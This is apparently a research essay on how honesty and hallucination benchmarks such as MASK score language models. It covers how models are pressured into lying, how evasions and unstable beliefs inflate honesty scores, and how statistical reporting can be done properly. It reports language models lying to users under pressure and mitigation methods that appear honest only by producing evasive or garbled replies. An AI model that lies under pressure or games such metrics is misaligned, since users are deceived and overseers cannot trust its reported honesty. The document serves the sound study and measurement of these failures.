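The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the true answer without seeing the question. It was right on 83% of the questions held out from training, where chance is 50%. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% with a simple classifier that used only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. According to their project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

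That pattern is partly natural, because the right response to a misconception is often "no". But a mitigation method that only made a model favor negative sentences could raise its score, much as a tendency to say "yes" can raise F1 on POPE. These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but they don't show that ordinary models use them. When Namjoo and colleagues removed 314 of the 790 answer pairs, their classifier's performance fell almost to chance, yet the ranking of 14 open models stayed similar (rank correlation 0.915).

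### How MASK tests for lies

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer and includes a prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to say something false. Some prompts ask the model to play a persona with something to hide, and others ask it to invent statistics or continue a misleading draft. The test then works as follows:

1. **Belief.** The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral setting. For yes/no propositions, they add two related questions whose answers should fit the first. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief".
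2. **Pressure.** They give the model the pressure prompt, which should not contain new evidence that might change its belief.
3. **Extraction.** A judge model works out what each response says about the proposition. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a clear position.
4. **Comparison.** A program compares the statement with the belief. The response is honest if they match, a lie if they differ, and evasive if it takes no clear position.

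Some examples skip the first step because the prompt supplies the relevant fact. MASK also doesn't check intent. Ren and colleagues instead tried to build it into the scenarios. Their hand labels matched the automated results on 86.4% of 150 examples.

The main honesty score is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lies. Grok 2 lied on 63.0%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Scores have risen a lot since then. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, is 96%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning.

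The lie rate also depends on how many times researchers repeat each pressure prompt. When Ren and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If the model had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, the rate would have risen to about 95%, so its lies were concentrated on certain prompts.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often under pressure (rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score). The size of the increase in lying depends on how the score treats responses that are neither honest nor lies.

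### Three ways to count an evasion

An evasion resembles an abstention on a factual test, except that the model may be able to answer correctly and avoid doing so. The table compares two invented models, C and D, on 100 pressure prompts each. Both have a stable belief about every proposition.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 25 |
| Lies | 30 | 20 |
| Evasive | 20 | 55 |
| Score if evasions count as honest | 70% | **80%** |
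| Score if evasions are left out | **63%** | 56% |
| Score if evasions count against the model | **50%** | 25% |

Model D leads only when evasions count as honest, as they do in MASK's main score. If D had lied 10 times and evaded 65 times, it would also lead when evasions are left out, by 71% to 63%.

The ranking of real models also changes. The next table uses Ren and colleagues' results, which combine evasions with cases where the model has no belief. If those responses count against a model, its score is the share of its responses that are honest.

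| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Score if "neither" counts as honest | Score if "neither" is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | **86.9%** | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | **47.6%** | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | **64.2%** |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 66.6% | 45.3% |

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the best official honesty score in the full results, although it was honest on only 14% of the examples. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the official measure but lower on the other two.

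In a comment on the online announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed excluding responses that are neither honest nor lies. The reader calculated that this weakens the correlation between accuracy and honesty from −0.72 to −0.57. The benchmark's developers defended their score by arguing that a model that always evades has told no explicit lies. But they also noted that MASK counts lies of omission as evasions, even though such lies can mislead users too. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

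The choice matters when a developer bases a safety limit on the score. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, for setting its limit at a 50% dishonesty rate on MASK. A model could meet that limit without giving any honest answers. Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it, at 71.9%, and xAI released the model anyway, arguing that it was meant for coding, not general use.

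### When a model has no stable belief

Scale Labs acknowledges that the honesty score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear. In the extreme case, a model that answers every yes/no question at random gives the same answer to the main question all three times in a quarter of cases, and both related answers also fit in a quarter of those. It therefore seems to have a belief about only 1 in 16 propositions. Its statement under pressure contradicts half of these apparent beliefs, so its lie rate is 1 in 32 and its honesty score is about 97%.

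Dropping the propositions on which a model has no belief can reverse a ranking. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 40 of 100 propositions and lies about 20 of them, while a large model has beliefs about 90 and lies about 36. If the honesty score is the share of all 100 propositions on which a model doesn't lie, the small model leads by 80% to 64%. If researchers count only the propositions on which each model has a belief, the small model's score falls to 50% and the large model leads with 60%.

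Ren and colleagues tried this correction, and the negative correlation between scale and honesty weakened. With ten runs of each prompt, it disappeared. They kept the original score partly because dropping different examples for each model might make comparisons unfair. For example, a small model may have stable beliefs only about well-known facts, and it may be easier or harder to pressure a model into lying about those.

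The same problem affects before-and-after comparisons. A mitigation method that damages a model's knowledge can make its beliefs less stable, which raises the official score. Dropping the affected examples removes that increase, but the two versions are then scored on different questions.

### Interventions that look honest

Ren and colleagues tested two ways of making Llama 2 models more honest. One was an extra instruction to be honest and truthful. The other, LoRRA, trains a small add-on that moves the model's internal activity toward the pattern it shows when prompted to be honest.

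| Gain in honesty score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | **+12.2%** | +8.8% |
| LoRRA | +6.6% | **+13.1%** |

These gains were reported only as a fall in lying, so some or all of the lies may have become evasions. LoRRA may also have made beliefs less stable, because it changes the model itself. The instruction could not have done this, because it was added only to the pressure prompts.

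*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives a clearer example of a misleading gain. It tested several training methods on two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, and excluded MASK examples on which a model had no belief. One method gave QwQ a low lie rate, but 32% of the model's reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. The paper concludes that the low rate is not honesty. A broken reply counts as "not a lie" because it asserts nothing false about the proposition. Excluding examples without a belief doesn't remove such replies. On R1, the same method produced coherent replies.

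Changes in grading can have an even larger effect. The table shows the dishonesty rates that xAI has published for successive Grok models.

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

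xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that honesty training reduced lying, yet both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4. The claim could still be true if xAI compared Grok 4.1 before and after that training, but the card gives no such figures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that better instruction-following may explain the later improvement. It doesn't describe the modification to MASK, and its figure for Grok 4 is the same as in the earlier card, so the two models may not have taken the same test.

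xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* introduced MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses the same test, so the increase from 0.67% to 1.90% is a fairer comparison than the drop from 27%. Without results for one model under both grading rules, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from the change in rules.

The new rule is defensible, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But in some MASK scenarios, a persona misinforms a user who doesn't know the facts. xAI's exception applies when the model is aware of the role-play, even if the user isn't. If the grader excuses these cases, it fails to count some of the lies that MASK was designed to detect.

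### Are the elicited answers beliefs?

A more basic objection is that language models may not have beliefs. A model's answer to a neutral prompt is just another output, so MASK may measure only whether the model's answers change between prompts. Lin and colleagues warned in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer.

Ren and colleagues reply that their definition requires only consistent answers without pressure, not belief in the human sense. They also cite evidence that models store facts and use them across different contexts, and they found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. When they then asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. This supports the labels, although GPT-4o's answers about whether it lied are also only model outputs.

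*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes a narrower claim, defining a model's "default belief" as what its usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A lie is then a departure from that position, regardless of what else may be happening inside the model.

Even if models have beliefs, the pressure prompt might change them. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that role-play can lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case stating it isn't a lie. A similar doubt applies to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which counts a model as lying when it abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. If a user says they have a PhD in mathematics, deferring to them on a mathematics question might be a reasonable change of mind. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that offer new evidence.

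Conversely, a model that gives the same false answer in neutral and pressured settings counts as honest but inaccurate, even if it has information that contradicts the answer. A mitigation method could therefore raise the honesty score by training the model to give the false answer in neutral settings too, and only the accuracy score would fall.

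## What an evaluation should report

A method can raise a model's honesty score while making its beliefs less accurate, so reporting only honesty can mislead readers. Other kinds of test leave similar gaps, and critics of mitigation research have recommended ways to close them.

| Recommendation | Source | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the method with greedy decoding | Yin and colleagues, Bendre and colleagues | Crediting the method with a gain that comes from removing random sampling |
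| Check whether answers change mostly in one direction | Yin and colleagues | Mistaking more "yes" answers for better perception |
| Count the correct answers that the method spoils | Yin and colleagues | Reporting the repairs without the damage |
| Include structureless controls | Bendre and colleagues | Crediting a mechanism with an effect that a constant or random noise also has |
| Plot right answers against wrong ones | Yona and colleagues | Overlooking how many right answers a lower error rate costs |
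| Show more right answers at the same error rate | Yona and colleagues | Mistaking more abstention for better selection |
| Test other tasks, such as reasoning and programming | Yona and colleagues | Missing damage outside the hallucination test |
| Check the judge against human labels for each system | Godbole and Jia | Mistaking a change in the judge's errors for a change in the model's |
| Don't rest a claim only on a judge's absolute error rates | Godbole and Jia | Treating the judge's own errors as hallucinations |

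A method can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, VCD beat greedy decoding in most COCO comparisons, but mainly by answering "yes" more often. Comparing it with a structureless control, such as a constant shift in the yes/no margin, can reveal this. When Bendre and colleagues used random noise as the control for captions, they averaged the scores over three runs so that the result didn't depend on a single random draw.

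Researchers who use human labels to adjust a judge's threshold should aim to reproduce the labeled hallucination rate, not maximize balanced accuracy. When Godbole and Jia chose the threshold by balanced accuracy, the estimated rates became less accurate on all four datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the average error rose from 3.9 to 14.8 percentage points. They also advise checking claims with different amounts of word overlap with the source, because judges' errors depend on that overlap.

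The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), also recommends checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample and using the same graders and criteria for every model. Using the same graders and criteria is necessary but not sufficient, because a grader can make different errors on the outputs of two systems.

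### A minimum table for yes/no tests

Suppose a new method changes 150 of a model's answers on a test with 3,000 questions. It corrects 90 wrong answers and makes 60 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 30. The table shows invented results that fit this description. The last column shows the baseline with its threshold lowered until it has as many false positives as the method.

| | Baseline, greedy | Method | Baseline, matched threshold |
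|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,200 | 1,272 | 1,273 |
| False negatives | 300 | 228 | 227 |
| False positives | 100 | 142 | 142 |
| True negatives | 1,400 | 1,358 | 1,358 |
| Class balance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes-rate | 43.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Answers fixed / spoiled | | 90 / 60 | 73 / 42 |

The method improves accuracy by one point, but it also adds 42 hallucinations. The matched baseline finds just as many objects, so the method has achieved nothing that a lower threshold would not. (The matched column assumes two equally wide bell curves. In a real study, researchers would measure it.)

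It helps to split the changes by type of question:

| | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 80 | 8 |
| Object absent | 10 | 52 |

Of the 150 changes, 132 are from "no" to "yes", which is the one-directional pattern that Yin and colleagues warn about.

To build the matched baseline, researchers need the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on each question, and they should preferably choose the constant on a separate set of images. If a company doesn't reveal its model's scores, they can instead use a prompt that encourages "yes" answers, though this is cruder. A paper should also state how its program reads the model's answers. None of the six mitigation papers that Jayakumar and Thilak examined did this.

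### Could the gain be chance?

The baseline and the method answer the same questions, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *b* and *c* are the two counts:

- χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

With 90 fixed and 60 spoiled, χ² is 29² / 150, or 5.6. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect, is about 0.018.

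*MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version of the test to compare language models. If the method has no effect, each changed answer is equally likely to be a repair or a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 150 tosses split at least as unevenly as 90 to 60, which is again about 0.018.

An unpaired test would treat the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of questions and give a p-value of about 0.25. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions.

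The net gain alone is not enough to calculate the p-value. All three results below have a net gain of 30.

| Fixed | Spoiled | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 28.0 | below 0.001 |
| 90 | 60 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 270 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

*IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify people, places and other entities from indirect clues, reports both counts. Adding worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt corrected 400 wrong answers and made 120 right ones wrong (χ² = 149.7), raising accuracy from 35.1% to 41.1%. Readers can see that the change clearly helped overall, but that almost a quarter of the changed answers got worse.

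Researchers should test questions about absent objects separately from questions about present ones, because a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy can hide an increase in hallucinations. In the invented example, the method corrected 10 wrong answers about absent objects but made 52 right ones wrong. McNemar's test on those questions alone gives a χ² of 27.1, so the evidence that hallucinations increased is stronger than the evidence that accuracy improved.

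### Why to resample by image

McNemar's test assumes that changes on different questions are independent. But POPE asks six questions about each photograph, so a method that causes a model to misread one photograph might make several answers wrong at once. The 3,000 questions would then provide less evidence than 3,000 independent questions.

With *m* questions per image, the standard error of the gain grows by a factor of:

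- √(1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the changes for two questions about the same image. If the questions in the example were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point gain would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points. With six questions per image, the interval includes zero once ρ exceeds about 0.11.

The correlation can also be negative. If a method makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question about a particular picture, it corrects answers about objects that are present and introduces errors about objects that are absent. These changes partly cancel, so the true interval is narrower.

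Researchers can allow for either case without estimating ρ, by resampling whole images:

1. Draw 500 images at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Include every question about each image drawn, and calculate the gain.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

Bendre and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals this way, with 10,000 resamples.

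Resampling by image also accounts for the repeated questions in POPE's three versions. The versions share the same "yes" questions, so pooling them can count one repaired answer three times. If all 150 changes in a pooled test were on those questions, there would be only 30 distinct repairs and 20 distinct losses, and the p-value would be 0.20 instead of 0.018. Similarly, researchers should resample whole biographies when they check several facts in each, and whole conversations when a test has several turns.

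### Minimum tables for the other formats

The figures in these tables are invented too. An evaluation of free-form answers should report at least the number of errors, the amount of correct content and the length of the answers. A useful control is the original model with an instruction to be brief.

| 500 image descriptions | Baseline | Baseline, asked to be brief | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 90 | 70 | 70 |
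| Real objects mentioned | 2,200 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Share of all real objects | 69% | 56% | 59% |
| Invented objects | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Descriptions with an invented object | 45% | 30% | 21% |

The method removes 180 invented objects, but brevity alone removes 120 of them. The other 60 are a real improvement, because the method also mentions more real objects than the brief baseline.

An evaluation should report the exact prompt with the table. When Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average length of some models' answers changed greatly. CHAIR scores on AMBER with the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.53 across the models they tested. If a judge counts the errors, the table should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version.

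For **short factual questions**, an evaluation should report at least the three outcome counts and a curve. A few points from the curve can go in the same table as the counts.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when 5 are wrong | Right when 10 are wrong | Right when 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 30 | 43 |
| Method | 36 | 12 | 52 | 24 | 33 | 43 |

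The method gives far fewer wrong answers at its own setting, mostly because it abstains more. It gives six more right answers than the baseline when users accept five errors per 100 questions, but no additional ones when they accept 20.

For **detectors**, the minimum is prevalence and both curve areas. The counts at the chosen threshold are also useful.

| 10,000 statements | Detector A | Detector B |
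|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hallucinations | 3% | 3% |
| AUROC (chance is 0.50) | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| PR-AUC (chance is 0.03) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 120 | 105 |
| Hallucinations missed | 180 | 195 |
| Sound statements flagged | 240 | 105 |

Detector A finds 15 more hallucinations but raises 135 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how much time someone has to check the flags.

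For honesty tests, an evaluation should report at least the numbers of honest answers, lies, evasions and dropped items. Broken replies should be counted separately, or they may be mistaken for evasions.

| 100 pressure prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 45 | 40 |
| Lies | 30 | 20 |
| Evasive | 14 | 13 |
| Unfinished or garbled | 1 | 7 |
| Dropped, no stable belief | 10 | 20 |

Honesty rises from 70% to 80% on MASK's main score, even though the model gives fewer honest answers. A fair comparison also needs results for the propositions on which both versions of the model have a stable belief, and how accurate those beliefs are.

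Denominators are easy to get wrong when researchers drop items. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), which tests honesty through games, recalculated two figures after they failed a check. It now reports one of its counts both for all 60 games (187) and for the 58 valid games (181).

### How much do papers report now?

General standards for AI evaluation are starting to appear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The guide has a section on analyzing and reporting results, and one of its intended uses is to inform purchasing decisions, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *New Report* introduces a publication on statistical methods and lists common weaknesses in benchmark reports, including unstated assumptions and poor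 estimates of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets reporting requirements for tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

These standards don't replace tables designed for hallucination research. The International Network's guide, for instance, doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which probably rules out tests of lying under pressure.

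Current reporting falls well short of even general standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, and the limit on output length. Both can change a hallucination score. When several organizations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences of that size could easily exceed the gain from a mitigation method.

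Statistical tests are also uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks and found that they rarely included any. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Neither review counts mitigation papers, and nobody seems to have published such a count. Of the five later decoding papers in the case study of contrastive decoding, two had a greedy baseline for their main POPE results and only one reported how far the yes-rate was from 50%. These papers are a small, non-random sample. A more recent mitigation paper, *HALMES* (2026), states in its checklist that it has no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, so the checklist made the omission easy to find but didn't prevent it.

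### One score or several?

Few buyers will compare this many numbers, and a leaderboard needs one figure to sort by. Critics object that a single figure hides the trade-offs. Yona and colleagues urge researchers to reject comparisons based on a single balance between errors and abstentions, but they also suggest F1 or AA-Omniscience's net score as a summary of accuracy and attempted accuracy.

Reuel and colleagues keep the headline scores but link each one to the test, subset and metric behind it. Their website has separate views for researchers and policy readers. The links make a score easier to trace, but a reader still has to decide whether fewer hallucinations are worth more omissions.

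A cost-weighted score makes that decision explicit. For a yes/no test with recall H, false positive rate F and a share π of positive cases, the average cost per question is:

- Cost = π × (1 − H) + *k* × (1 − π) × F

The weight *k* is the harm of one hallucination divided by the harm of one overlooked object. The next table applies the formula to the invented yes/no results. A lower result is better.

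| Cost per 1,000 questions | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|
| π = 50%, *k* = 1 | 133 | **123** |
| π = 50%, *k* = 2 | **167** | 171 |
| π = 10%, *k* = 1 | **80** | 100 |

With π at 50% and *k* at 1, the ranking is the same as by accuracy. The method loses its lead if hallucinations are twice as harmful as omissions (*k* = 2), or if only a tenth of the questions are about present objects (π = 10%). A paper that reports such a score therefore has to state both π and *k*.

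Developers could choose the weights that make their own method look best. Declaring the weights before running the test would prevent this, and Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework already includes preregistration. No single set of weights will suit every buyer. The International Network's guide gives the example of hiring software, where one company may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about not letting weak ones through. If developers publish the full counts, each buyer can apply its own weights.

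When comparing a method with its own baseline, the break-even value of *k* may be a better headline figure. Here it is about 1.7 when π is 50%, so the method is worthwhile only if a hallucination does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as an omission. When π is 10%, the break-even value is about 0.2. A leaderboard still needs declared weights, because each pair of models has its own break-even value.
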